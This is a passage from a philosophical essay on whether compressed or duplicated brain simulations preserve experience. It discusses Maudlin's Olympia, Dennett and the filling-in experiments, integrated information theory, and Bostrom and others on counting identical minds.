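| One cell per neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run lengths, updated while compressed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reused results | The first time | Yes, but in longer jumps | Yes |
| Table of next states | Yes | Only by picking out an entry | Yes |
| Block's table | No | No | Yes, in what it says |
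| Recording | Yes | No | No |

### Maudlin's lazy machine

The reply to the animated image depends on what would have happened if a pixel, or a neuron, had been different. Maudlin thinks that facts of this kind cannot matter to experience. He argues that the following three claims contradict one another:

1. Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has a certain experience, such as a toothache, while it runs.
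2. A machine can have an experience only if it is carrying out a computation that is not trivial.
3. What a system experiences over a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

To show this, Maudlin looks for the machine that could run the program with the least activity. He begins with an ordinary one called Klara, which reads and writes a tape made of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He lines up the troughs in the order Klara visits them during one run. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds another at the later point in the line and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always match. An arm that moves steadily from left to right can then make all of Klara's changes to the tape.

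*Re: Implementation*, a 1999 mailing list post, works through a tiny example. A machine has two memory cells, which hold 0 and 1. It moves right, writes 0, moves left, writes 1 and stops. The lazy version needs five troughs. Troughs one, four and five are joined by pipes, represent the first cell and start empty. Troughs two and three are also joined, represent the second cell and start full. The arm moves along the line, emptying trough three and filling trough five.

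The arm would do this whatever the troughs held, so it is no better than a recording. Maudlin therefore gives it a backup. He puts a float in every trough, set at the level the water will have when the arm arrives, and connects each float by a chain to a spare copy of Klara. A block of wood jams the copy's gears at the corresponding point in the program. The float stays still if the water is at the expected level. Otherwise it moves and pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over.

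Maudlin calls the complete machine Olympia. It would respond correctly to any tape, so it is running the program, and by the first claim it has a toothache. But on the expected tape no float moves and no copy of Klara starts. All the activity comes from the arm, and by the second claim the arm has no toothache when it works without the backup. Since the physical activity is the same with or without the backup, the first two claims together contradict the third.

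Small changes to the idle machinery make this look stranger. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy, without touching anything. The copies would now jam if they started, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should vanish. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. The toothache should stop on the day they become too weak to pull out the blocks, although the arm moves exactly as it did the day before.

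Someone who thinks minds are computations might answer that the physical activity does differ in these cases, because different things would have happened under other conditions. Maudlin compares Olympia to a pinball machine. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons. Removing the pins changes only what would have happened after a different shot.

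The remaining option is to reject the third claim, but Maudlin thinks this has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose two recordings of a person's brain, taken at different times, show every neuron firing in exactly the same pattern. Scientists would conclude that the person had the same experience both times. Someone who rejects the claim has to allow that the person might have been unconscious the second time because a connection had been cut between two neurons that took no part in the activity. According to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, Bruno Marchal had independently made a similar argument in 1988.

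### Bishop's robots and the broken camera

Bishop's argument, in which he deletes the unused branches of a robot's program one by one, has the same target. He begins with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions unless somebody applies a brake. If nobody touches the brake for a minute, the wheel can only repeat one sequence, and a car's milometer could match it if its readings were given the right labels. Bishop claims the same holds for any program whose inputs are known in advance.

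Chalmers objects that the last robot no longer responds to its input. In reply, Bishop imagines a fault that cuts the first robot's camera off from the memory that stores its picture, so that the memory always holds a red square. The robot will now report a red square whatever is in front of it, but Bishop thinks that losing the connection could hardly have ended its experience of red.

This answers an objection about the robot's eyes better than one about its internal states. If someone changed the picture in the memory to a blue square after the fault, the rest of the robot would still react, but the robot with deleted branches would not. Chalmers's definition of a computation covers changes to internal states as well as to inputs, so he can treat the two robots differently.

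### What the idle machinery might do

Chalmers can also reject Maudlin's third claim. In his view, a system's organization includes what it would do from other states, so the idle copies of Klara help determine which computation Olympia is carrying out. Bishop thinks this makes experience depend on something non-physical. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, the abstract of a talk, announces a rebuttal. Bishop's charge does look too strong, since the jammed gears and rusty chains are physical differences. But Maudlin's intuition is that an experience such as a toothache is something that happens, and these differences don't change what the machine actually does.

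Intelligence fits Chalmers's answer better than pain does. Understanding arithmetic depends on being able to do sums that one may never do, just as a building's fire protection depends on sprinklers that may never go off. Maudlin accepts that such abilities might depend on unused possibilities, but he still finds it odd that Olympia could solve a problem intelligently and then, after someone had put the pieces of metal in, solve it stupidly in exactly the same way.

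If the simulated neurons' states are on the tape, each neuron has its own trough or set of connected troughs, so Olympia does not obviously fail the requirement that each component have its own region.

Others think Maudlin is wrong about what it takes to carry out a computation. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, says that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and actual computations. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, accepts that consciousness depends on activity and argues that computation can too. On his theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so a machine does not need the extra structure. This is nearly the opposite of Chalmers's reply, because the idle copies of Klara play no part in Klein's account.

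Klein returned to the problem in *Olympia and Other O-Machines*. Turing had imagined machines that could consult an "oracle", which supplies an answer in one step without working it out. Klein argues that Olympia, which only reproduces a prepared series of changes, belongs with these machines, even if it would have behaved like a Turing machine in other circumstances. He classifies machines by where someone can intervene, which in an ordinary machine is at each basic operation, with the later steps following from the change. He thinks Olympia still computes something, but that facts about it do not undermine arguments about Turing machines.

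Maudlin concludes that running a certain kind of program is not sufficient for having a mind, though he allows that it may be necessary. He does not claim that only brains can be conscious. He suggests that Olympia lacks active causal connections between its states. When one neuron makes another fire, something passes between them, but the water in Olympia's troughs doesn't affect what the arm does next. On this view Olympia never has a toothache, so jamming the idle copies doesn't take away any experience.

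### Replaying a living brain

A thought experiment about real neurons separates the two requirements. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine recording every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then manipulate her brain in three stages and ask at each one whether she still sees green:

1. Electrodes force every neuron to repeat its recorded activity. They override the signals that the neurons send one another, so no neuron's firing depends on any other's. She presses the button again.
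2. A flash of light blocks all the synapses. The neurons fire as before, because the electrodes control them.
3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex and keep it alive, and the replay continues in both parts. Further cuts could eventually leave single neurons scattered far apart.

If spikes alone cause experience, she should see green throughout, even when her neurons are scattered. Gidon and colleagues find that many theories of consciousness give no clear reason to disagree. Integrated information theory implies that she loses consciousness at the first stage, because the neurons no longer affect one another. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field imply that she may lose it at the third stage, when surgery changes the shape of the field. Global workspace theory could imply either that she loses consciousness or that she keeps it, since the electrodes would reproduce the same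 pattern of broadcasting.

They also ask why brains should differ from hearts. If electrodes made every cell of a heart repeat its recorded activity, the heart would still pump blood. A functionalist can answer that pumping is an effect on the blood, while experience may consist in how neurons affect one another. The dispute could eventually have practical consequences, because some blind people can see with electrodes implanted in the visual cortex. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes could at some point make their vision worse.

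Functionalists who follow Chalmers should say that she stops seeing green at the first stage, since the replay is a recording that uses her own neurons. But the electrodes create a difficulty for this view. Each electrode injects only as much current as it takes to hold a neuron at the recorded voltage. Suppose, unrealistically, that her brain returned to exactly its earlier state, that she saw the same light, and that nothing in her brain was random. Her neurons would then repeat the recorded pattern by themselves, and ideal electrodes would inject nothing. Yet if one neuron had failed to fire, the electrodes would have injected current to keep all the others firing as recorded. So her neurons would no longer respond correctly to changes, even though they would be making one another fire just as they do in anyone else.

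It is hard to believe that idle electrodes could blind her. If seeing depends on earlier activity actually producing later activity, she sees green while the electrodes are idle and may stop when they take over. This seems the better answer. It suggests that the usual requirement about what would have happened if things had gone differently is a test for the right kind of causation, and that idle equipment can make the test give the wrong result.

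### Silent neurons and run lengths

Run-length encoding does well whether one requires the right responses or the right causes. The rule for counts gives the right next row from every starting state, so the program, unlike a recording, responds correctly when someone silences a neuron. The program also works out each list from the one before. The firing run gets longer because the program has found a firing run and applied the rule to it, without using a stored answer or an outside controller. Someone who objects that neuron 12 alone never makes neuron 13 fire, because the whole run acts together, is again requiring each neuron to have its own physical part.

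Run-length encoding does leave out idle parts. The ordinary program stores the eight silent neurons at the left of the row in eight cells, while the compressed program stores them as one count. The compressed program still preserves what those neurons would have done, because it splits the run as soon as one of them fires. Maudlin's piece of metal, by contrast, leaves all the idle parts in place but prevents them from responding as they would have. Compression therefore loses nothing that matters if idle parts matter only because of how they would respond, as Chalmers thinks, or if they do not matter at all, as Maudlin and Klein think. An objection to dropping them has to come from a theory, such as integrated information theory, on which a silent neuron contributes simply by being a separate thing that could have fired.

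## Whether a uniform experience needs many identical neural states

Someone looking at an evenly painted red wall sees red at every point on it, but her brain may not need a separate state for each patch of red. It might register only the edges of the wall and the fact that it is red throughout. In that case it would already be doing something like run-length encoding, and she would still see the whole wall. If her brain does need a separate state for each patch, merging those states would remove most of the wall from her experience, and run-length encoding would do the most damage where it saves the most memory. This is one of the few questions in the dispute on which laboratory experiments have any bearing.

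### Colouring by numbers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the brain does not need to fill in what it can label. His paper *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992) compares two ways of storing a picture of a parrot. A bit-map stores a colour number for every pixel. The other method works like a colouring book, with an outline and one number for each region. Dennett notes that PC Paintbrush, a drawing program of the time, saved pictures to disk in a similar way; its files used run-length encoding. Both methods specify the colour of every point, but only the bit-map lists each point separately.

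In his view, people who assume that the brain must use a bit-map confuse the properties of a representation with the properties of what it represents. A sentence about the moon's orbit can describe continuous motion although no part of the sentence moves. Similarly, a single label could represent a large area as evenly red. We can tell by introspection that the wall looks red all over, but not which method the brain used to represent it.

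His best example is a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Only the centre of your vision is sharp enough to recognise a face, and the portraits further out register as blobs. Yet you see at once that the wall is covered in Marilyns. Dennett thinks the brain almost certainly doesn't produce a detailed copy of each portrait. It identifies one or a few and treats the rest as "more Marilyns".

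He gives a similar account of the blind spot, the part of each eye where the optic nerve leaves and there are no light receptors. It covers an area about ten full moons wide, but if you close one eye and look at a wall, you see no hole, whether the wall is plain blue or plaid. Continuing a plaid pattern across the gap would take elaborate work, and if the brain can do without that, he sees no reason for it to fill in the blue.

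Dennett applies the same idea to time. In a 1976 experiment, Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a spot of one colour, then a spot of another colour a short distance away. People saw a single spot move across and change colour abruptly about halfway. Their brains could not have registered the second colour before the second flash. Dennett argues that their brains did not need to produce the missing positions afterwards, only to conclude that a spot had moved and changed colour. If he is right, people can seem to see a series of positions without a matching series of brain states. That would make it less obvious that a simulation loses experiences when it skips steps.

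One could object that a label explains why someone judges that the wall is red all over, but not why it looks that way to her. Dennett answers that he can make no sense of the difference between something really seeming pink to a person and her judging that it seems pink. Anyone who believes in such a difference will need another reason to think labels are enough.

### Whether the brain has to match the experience

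Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998), in *Finding out about filling-in*, call the assumption that Dennett attacks "analytic isomorphism". This is the doctrine that an explanation of what someone sees must end at a stage in the brain where the neural activity has the same form as the experience. For an even red wall, that would usually mean an even sheet of activity. They reject the doctrine, partly because visual areas send signals to one another in both directions, so no stage is clearly the last one. The doctrine is also stricter than the older isomorphism it is named after. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler held that experience and brain activity share an organisation, such as which parts group together, but he did not extend this to colour or brightness.

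Pessoa and colleagues add that the doctrine would be plausible only if each type of experience were identical to one type of neural state. If the same experience can occur in different neural states, or in something other than neurons, an experience and its neural state need not have the same form. Anyone who thinks a simulated brain could see red accepts that experience can occur in something other than neurons. A functionalist therefore can't defend requiring a separate piece of hardware for each neuron just by pointing out that the wall looks red everywhere.

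But it doesn't follow that Dennett is right about what brains do. Pessoa and colleagues treat that as a factual question, and they suspect that the answer differs for brightness, texture and outlines. They also find that he doesn't always distinguish between the brain attaching a label to a region and the brain having no representation of the region and ignoring the lack. Only labelling resembles run-length encoding, because the list (8, 4, 4) still covers every neuron in the row. Ignoring a region would be like leaving some neurons out of the list.

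Dennett agreed that experiments could settle this, and wrote that it would be impressive to see a colour spread slowly outwards from the lines that produced it. In 1993 he suggested looking for effects that could occur only if the brain represented the details as well as the conclusion.

### What the experiments found

In 1991 V. S. Ramachandran and Richard Gregory created artificial blind spots in people with normal sight. The participants kept their eyes still while viewing a plain grey square on a background of twinkling noise, like static on an untuned television. They reported that the square faded within a few seconds and the noise then seemed to cover the whole area. A label meaning "noise here too" would explain these reports as well as a bit-map would, so they don't show which one the brain used.

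In a 1995 study, Peter De Weerd and colleagues showed people a texture with a hole in it, eight degrees from the point where the viewers fixed their eyes. As the hole was enlarged from 1 to 12.8 degrees, people took longer to see it fill in. The researchers then showed the same displays to two awake monkeys and recorded from neurons in visual areas V2 and V3 that respond to the part of the view inside the hole. Some of these neurons at first fired less than they did when the texture had no hole. Over several seconds their firing rose to a similar level, and the timing followed that of the human reports. This looks like point-by-point filling-in. However, the monkeys' task was to keep their eyes still, so the study compares the activity of monkeys' neurons with people's reports of what they saw.

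There is also evidence that brightness spreads inwards from edges. Michael Paradiso and Ken Nakayama (1991) flashed a disc for 16 milliseconds and followed it with a pattern of lines, such as a smaller circle. When the circle appeared 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disc, the middle of the disc looked dark, as if the circle had stopped the brightness from spreading inwards. A circle that appeared later than that made little difference. The further the lines were from the edge of the disc, the later they had their greatest effect. Paradiso and Nakayama estimated that brightness travels at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second, so it would take 33 to 45 milliseconds to reach a point five degrees from the edge. This is close to the result that Dennett said would impress him, though the spread is much too fast to watch. Pessoa and colleagues argue that distance should not matter if the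 brain applies a single label to the whole region.

Ikuya Murakami (1995) used an aftereffect of the kind that Dennett had asked for. If you watch something move for a while, still objects then seem to drift the other way. Murakami had people watch motion with one eye, and they saw it continue across the blind spot. They then saw the aftereffect in the same part of the view through the other eye, which has receptors there. The filled-in motion had therefore affected some of the same neurons as real motion does. In an earlier study by Cumming and Friend (1980), tilted stripes also seemed to continue across the blind spot, but the filled-in part did not appear to add to the stripes' aftereffect. Pessoa and colleagues point out that the brain may complete the stripes at a later stage than the one that produces the aftereffect.

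In 1984, Rüdiger von der Heydt and colleagues reported that almost half the neurons they examined in area V2 of monkeys responded to illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the light doesn't change. This is good evidence that the brain represents these edges rather than merely failing to notice that they are missing. It helps less in deciding between a bit-map and a colouring book, because a colouring book needs outlines too.

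Results for the blind spot itself conflict. Recording from anaesthetised animals, Fiorani and colleagues (1992) found that about 20 per cent of the neurons they tested in the blind-spot region of the primary visual cortex, V1, responded to stimuli crossing the blind spot. In a brain-scanning study, *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot*, people watched a bar sweep across one eye's field of view. None reported seeing the bar split in two as it passed through the blind spot, yet the matching region of V1 showed no response. The study was not designed to measure filling-in, but it suggests that later visual areas probably produce it. If so, someone can see an unbroken bar without an unbroken strip of activity in V1, though another area might still contain one.

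Later research has found effects similar to Dennett's wallpaper. The review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes the uniformity illusion, which Otten and colleagues studied in 2017. People stared at the centre of a display whose surroundings differed from it in shape, texture, motion or some other feature. After a while, the surroundings seemed to take on the centre's features. Either a single label for the whole display or signals spreading outwards from the centre would explain this.

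Neither of the two explanations has been established. *Computational modeling of color perception with biologically plausible spiking neural networks* calls them the symbolic and the isomorphic theory and describes the underlying mechanism as unclear. *Hierarchical brain dynamics supporting visual perceptual transitions* explains why researchers continue to use filling-in: the experience changes while the display stays the same, so they can look for brain activity that follows what people see rather than what is on the screen.

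The evidence for spreading is fairly strong for brightness, so Dennett was probably wrong to deny all filling-in. In their reply to critics, *Filling-in is for finding out* (1998), Pessoa, Thompson and Noë still hold that some completion depends on neural activity laid out like a map, and still reject analytic isomorphism. The two claims are compatible. The brain might spread a signal across a region because its neurons connect mostly to their neighbours and it has no easier way to reach them all, in which case the look of the wall might not depend on the spreading.

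Filling-in would also make a simulated brain easier to compress. If the brain uses a bit-map, many neurons are in similar states when someone looks at a plain wall, and a program could merge any whose states match exactly. There would be fewer duplicates to merge if the brain used labels instead.

### Why a dark screen might need a grid of neurons

Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, think that labels leave out most of what we experience. Their example is an empty canvas. You can attend to a spot of any size anywhere on it. That spot overlaps other spots, the overlap is itself a spot, two overlapping spots make up a larger one, and larger spots contain smaller ones. In their view, these countless spots and relations make the canvas feel extended. The words "blank canvas" can convey all this only because the listener already knows what space feels like. In terms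 of the dispute about decoders, the description can be short because the listener's decoder supplies the rest.

To explain this experience, Haun and Tononi used integrated information theory to analyse a row of eight units, all of them off. Each unit affected itself strongly and its immediate neighbours weakly. The units form 255 possible groups, and 133 of these had causes and effects that did not reduce to those of their parts. Most of the 133 overlapped, combined and contained one another just as the spots on a canvas do. When Haun and Tononi rewired the same number of units more or less at random, they found 153 such groups, but none had the full set of spatial relations.

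They therefore think that grids of neurons at the back of the cortex make visual space feel extended even when we look at a dark sky and the neurons are nearly silent, because on this theory silent neurons still contribute. They also discuss a system with one cause–effect link for the whole row and none for its parts, which could not feel extended and would at most feel like a single undifferentiated lump. By this reasoning, a chip that replaced a grid of silent units with one counter would lose the experience of an empty space.

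Haun and Tononi's account differs from analytic isomorphism because it matches experience to what the units could do to one another, and eight silent units have no pattern of activity that could resemble a canvas. The recordings of De Weerd and others therefore do not test the account directly. Haun and Tononi rely instead on evidence from people with damage to the visual cortex on one side, who often lose half of visual space without noticing that anything is missing. The space these people can imagine shrinks as well. This fits the theory, but a functionalist would also expect people to lose part of their vision along with the neurons that process it.

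A more specific prediction is that changing the connections within a grid should warp the space someone experiences. To begin testing this, Tononi, Haun and a colleague repeatedly flashed pairs of points at the same two positions, hoping to change the connections between the corresponding neurons. Afterwards, more widely spaced points looked closer together than before. But changing a connection also changes the signals that pass through it, so any theory on which the brain uses those signals to judge distance could explain the result. The distinctive part of the prediction is that experience could change without any change in neural activity. This is hard to test because a person can report a difference only if some of her neurons behave differently.

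Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, explicitly separate experience from behaviour. They simulated two simple systems that turn an eye towards a dot. Each had seven middle units, one for each receptor in the eye. In the "grid" these units also affected their neighbours, and in the "map" they did not. Both systems usually centred the dot within 50 time steps, and their input-output relations were almost the same (correlation 0.97). But the grid formed one structure with 79 irreducible groups, while the map divided into seven separate units. Grasso and colleagues conclude that only a brain made of grids could see the dot at a place in space.

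They also describe what would happen if someone scrambled the connections from the eye to the grid, then scrambled the connections to the muscles to compensate. The eye would follow a moving dot much as before, but the dot would appear to jump about at random. If the same rewiring also left a person's speech unchanged, she would describe a smooth movement while seeing the dot jump about. Functionalists will count this against the theory, for the same reason that Chalmers finds it implausible that someone's red could turn to blue and back without her noticing.

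### The wall and the brain are different things to encode

Experiments on filling-in examine how a brain encodes a wall, while the question about simulation is how a computer encodes a brain. A brain might represent a red wall with a label that consists of neurons 9 to 12 in the toy row firing together. The patches of the wall would then need no neurons of their own. But a simulation would still have to track those four neurons, and run-length encoding would give them one shared counter. The label doesn't show whether each of the four should have its own memory cell.

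A label in the brain also differs from run-length encoding because other neurons respond to the label, so it affects what the person thinks and does. An entry in a run-length list groups neurons because they are in the same state and next to each other in memory, even if one is involved in seeing the wall and the next in hearing a voice. A label may also discard information, whereas run-length encoding keeps every difference between the neurons. If one Marilyn at the edge of your vision had a moustache, the label "more Marilyns" would leave it out.

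If the brain labels uniform areas instead of filling in every point, that would still weaken the case for one-to-one correspondence, because a person could experience many identical patches without having a separate state for each. Defenders of the one-to-one claim could reply that each neuron needs its own part even if each patch does not, but they could no longer cite the look of the wall as evidence. If the brain does fill in every point, that would show that human brains have a state for each patch, but not that seeing the wall requires one. Defenders would still need a theory of why the separate parts matter. Haun and Tononi have such a theory, but it implies that the uncompressed simulation would have no mind either.

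## Whether merging identical states reduces the amount of experience

Two people with the same toothache have more pain between them than one person does, although neither toothache is any worse. Compression could likewise change how much experience there is without changing what a simulated person experiences. Run-length encoding merges neurons within one brain, such as neurons 9 to 12 of the toy row, while shared storage merges two whole brains. Shared storage seems much more likely to affect the amount of experience because it removes a whole brain's worth of computation.

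### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same physical state have two experiences (Duplication) or one (Unification). The experiences would feel the same either way, so asking the brains' owners would not help. Bostrom instead examines what each answer implies about ethics and evidence.

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. According to Unification, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks it probably is. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly occur somewhere, whatever we did, so Unification would imply that nobody could ever cause any pain.

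Bostrom's argument about evidence also assumes a very large universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin, but a few observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1. If Duplication is true, those observers are rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If Unification is true, each possible experience of taking a reading occurs only once, so wrong readings are as common as right ones and we learn nothing from ours. He adds that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

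On a mailing list in 2008, a contributor who signs as Bruno called the ethical argument "wishful thinking". This is partly fair, since a theory can be true even if it makes ethics harder. But Bruno instead holds that every experience occurs, some relatively more often than others, and on that view copies regain much of the importance they lose under Unification.

### Where one experience becomes two

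If two computers running the same program have two experiences, the second must appear at some point when one computer turns into two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that simulates a person and her surroundings, and he divides it in four steps:

1. Current flows along each wire as usual.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through each wire. No current happens to cross it.
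3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the place of the imaginary plane.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Bostrom thinks the second experience appears at step 3, because imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving two circuits apart should make no difference if they already work separately. Before step 3, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around the blockage through the lower half. Afterwards, each half of the circuit could carry out a different computation if it received different inputs.

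He also considers replacing each logic gate, one at a time, with a pair of gates whose outputs join again before reaching the next pair. He thinks this would not double the experience, because a single gate is too simple to have an experience and the pairs cannot carry out separate computations. In his view, a second experience begins only when a separate stretch of circuitry is large enough, for long enough, to have an experience by itself.

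This suggests that merging neurons within one brain is harmless. The machine carries out the row's computation once, whether it uses sixteen cells or (8, 4, 4). The comparison is imperfect, because each of Bostrom's pairs acts as one gate, whereas neurons 9 to 12 are four neurons with different neighbours. But four cells are too simple to have an experience, so replacing them with a counter does not remove one. Merging could reduce the amount of experience only if two regions, each capable of consciousness by itself, went through identical states for some time, which would practically never happen in a real brain. Haun and Tononi would still object to merging a grid of neurons, but their objection is about what the person would experience rather than how much.

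### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom concludes that a machine can have a fraction of an experience. He imagines an AND gate that gives the right output 99 per cent of the time. If a toy row of 1,000 neurons were built from equally unreliable OR gates, each step would need 999 gates, and all of them would work in only about one step in 23,000. A simulated brain built this way would almost certainly go wrong at once, but it could in principle get through an entire run by luck.

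Whether the lucky machine carried out the computation depends on how reliable its gates were. Perfectly reliable gates would have carried it out, while purely random ones would have produced the result by coincidence. Bostrom finds it implausible that a full experience suddenly appears at some exact level of reliability. He concludes that the amount of experience increases smoothly with reliability, so a machine might produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind. If the amount of a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, it would feel just as bad to whoever had it. There would be less of it in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two do. He allows that one could instead say there is no fact about whether the machine ran the program, but he thinks fractions would make that answer more precise.

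This applies to gates that are unpredictable by nature. If a gate were reliable but a separate device sometimes disabled it, Bostrom thinks we may judge that a run in which the device never acted counts in full.

On reliable hardware, a compressed brain would therefore have one whole experience, as the uncompressed brain would. On unreliable hardware, compression could make a whole step more likely to run correctly. If the row of 1,000 has one firing run, the program has to update only two ten-bit counts, which might take 40 gates, and all 40 would work two times in three. Compression would then increase the amount of experience if that amount depended on the reliability of the whole step, but Bostrom ties it to the reliability of the individual components, which compression does not change.

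The possibility of fractional amounts of experience also weakens the fading-qualia argument. Chalmers thought that if Joe's experience faded as chips replaced his neurons, Joe would be badly wrong about how red the shirts looked to him. Bostrom points out that the amount of experience could shrink while the shirts looked as red as ever, in which case Joe would make no mistake. The same could happen to a simulated woman as a programmer compressed her brain region by region. This removes one argument for thinking that her experience would survive but does not show that it would fade, and Bostrom draws the same limited conclusion about Chalmers's principle.

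### Two simulations that share one list

Suppose two simulated rows of neurons, A and B, share the list (8, 4, 4) until neuron 3 fires only in A and the program gives A its own list. If these were brains, Bostrom's view would imply two experiences after the split. Before the split, there should be only one experience, because there is one process with two names, and saying that the list belongs to both A and B seems much like imagining a plane through a wire.

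Bostrom's emphasis on what would have happened complicates this. If A had received a different input earlier, the program would have split the list earlier, and B would have been unaffected. In that respect, A and B were independent from the start. But if a memory fault had changed the shared list, it would have changed both. The answer depends on whether a different input or a memory fault is the right test.

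The forum post *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value* shows why different inputs are a poor test for counting minds. It describes a program that gives every real number its own simulated computer. If a user starts a happy mind on all the computers numbered from 0 to 10, the program runs that mind once and makes a second copy only when part of the range receives a different command. The user has apparently created uncountably many happy minds. The post concludes that utilitarianism is incompatible with moral concern for digital minds, but it is simpler to conclude that assigning many numbers to one running mind does not create many minds.

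A real computer can make only as many copies as its memory has room for. If the number of minds depends on what would happen with different inputs, it would therefore also depend on how much memory is free, and removing an unused memory chip would reduce the number of people in pain. This is as odd as a toothache stopping because the chains on Maudlin's idle machinery have rusted. Klein's account of computation, which Bostrom also mentions, avoids the problem. Under that account, the insulated halves of the computer are separate because each has a full set of parts with their own dispositions. Two simulations that share one list have only one such set, so there is one experience until they split.

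A program could also share only part of what it stores. Two simulations of the same person could use one table of synapses if the synapses did not change. That table takes up 1.2 petabytes, while a second set of voltages and spikes would add only about 0.7 terabytes. Bostrom's view suggests there would be two experiences, because the program would update the two sets of neurons separately. A fault in the shared table would still affect both simulations.

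A similar question arises for chatbots. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that clusters of GPUs often interweave the computations for many chat responses. If such computations would be conscious when run separately, one could coherently hold that the cluster contains many minds or at most one. Shiller does not think it is clear how to decide.

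### Slicing a water computer

If every separate run counts, experience is easy to multiply. *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes a computer that uses water instead of electricity. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past it into a drain. Swapping the drain and the output gives an XOR gate, and these two gates are enough to build any digital circuit.

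In one thought experiment, a computer runs on water flowing through pipes and gates. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet lengthwise through all of them, dividing each stream in two. The halves are now separate computers running the same program, and no water passes between them. Pressing the button again removes the sheet and rejoins them. If each computer has its own experience, the first press creates a second experience without adding any water, and the next press removes it. If the pipes were wide enough, dividing every piece in half ten times would produce 1,024 experiences.

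Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". They grant that a theorist may accept it, but some people expect the amount of experience to depend on the amount of physical material. Responding to a similar worry about Bostrom's wires in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik says that no law conserves consciousness the way physical laws conserve mass and energy. He also points out that talk of what "you" would notice already assumes how many of you there are, which is a problem for the objection that the simulated person would not notice the insulation going in.

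His reply seems right for functionalists. They already think a small chip could have the same experience as a large one, so they have no reason to expect the total amount of experience to depend on the amount of water. The sudden change at the press of a button is harder to accept, but Bostrom's fractions would make the change gradual if the sheet leaked at first.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that theories based on physical fields could avoid the problem, because each half of a sliced field would have less energy than the whole. But a simulated brain has no field of its own. If such a theory is right, sharing storage changes the amount of experience only by changing the computer's field, and the experience in that field need not resemble a simulated person's.

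Sharing storage between two brains is like removing the sheet that divides a sliced brain, so anyone who accepts that slicing doubles the experience should also accept that merging two copies halves it.

### Counting identical experiences once

One can avoid the exploit by holding that identical computations share a single experience, however many machines run them. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) explores this possibility without committing himself to it. He imagines simulating exactly the same life of a woman called Alice many times. "Replication futility" is the view that these repeated runs have no more value than a single run. The weaker "replication inferiority" is the view that they have less value than the same number of different lives.

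Replication futility could be true because repeated experiences add no value or because there is only one set of experiences. In support of the second reason, Kent suggests that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing should not matter. He adds that this number is hard to determine, because one could count a single computer as several parallel ones by subdividing each wire. Bostrom's answer to this last point is that the subdivisions cannot work independently until someone insulates them from each other.

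Copies that stop being identical create a more serious difficulty. Suppose that two brains on separate machines share one experience, and then one bit changes in one of them. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy see three options:

- *Any difference creates a second experience.* Changing one bit can then create an entire second toothache, which is as much of an exploit as slicing.
- *The second experience appears gradually.* It is then unclear which brain contributes the extra fraction, or what it means to have part of an experience.
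- *The second experience appears at a threshold.* The exploit then occurs at the threshold.

If neuron 14 is also firing in one copy of the toy row, that copy starts as 0000000011110100 and reaches 0000000011111111 after two steps. The original takes four steps to reach the same state, and the two copies are identical from then on. If two brains behaved like this, the number of experiences would go from two back to one, even though the machines had never affected each other.

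Someone who counts identical experiences as one can reply that changing the last digit of one voltage may not change what a person feels. The two brains would then still share an experience, even though lossless compression could no longer store them as one. But the smallest difference in feeling would still create a second experience.

Kent gives a reason to favor the gradual option. If two simulated Alices differ only in that one briefly sees a single point in a slightly different shade, he thinks their lives together should be worth almost exactly as much as two identical ones. We also don't need to say which Alice contributes the extra value, just as neither of two overlapping circles is responsible for the extra area they cover together. But Kent has no measure of how similar two lives are, and he warns strongly against using one to rank existing people.

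He also sees no compelling reason to treat copies that run one after another differently from copies that run side by side. Hashlife stores identical squares once, wherever and whenever they occur, and reuses their results. This loses no experience if identical experiences count only once, even when they occur at different times, but it loses the repetitions if every run counts.

### An amount that depends on the decoder

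Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, proposes that the amount of experience depends on how hard it is to get from the physical events to the mind. He imagines a philosopher who learns that a scientist has scanned his brain and is running a simulation of it. The philosopher cannot tell whether he is the original or the copy. If he leaves the room by the red door, the original will receive a lot of money, but the copy will die under torture. If he leaves by the blue door, the original will get no money, and the simulation will end painlessly, without the copy noticing.

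To estimate his chances of being the original, Leuenberger looks for the shortest program that could produce a description of his experience. It would have four parts:

1. The program computes the entire history of the universe.
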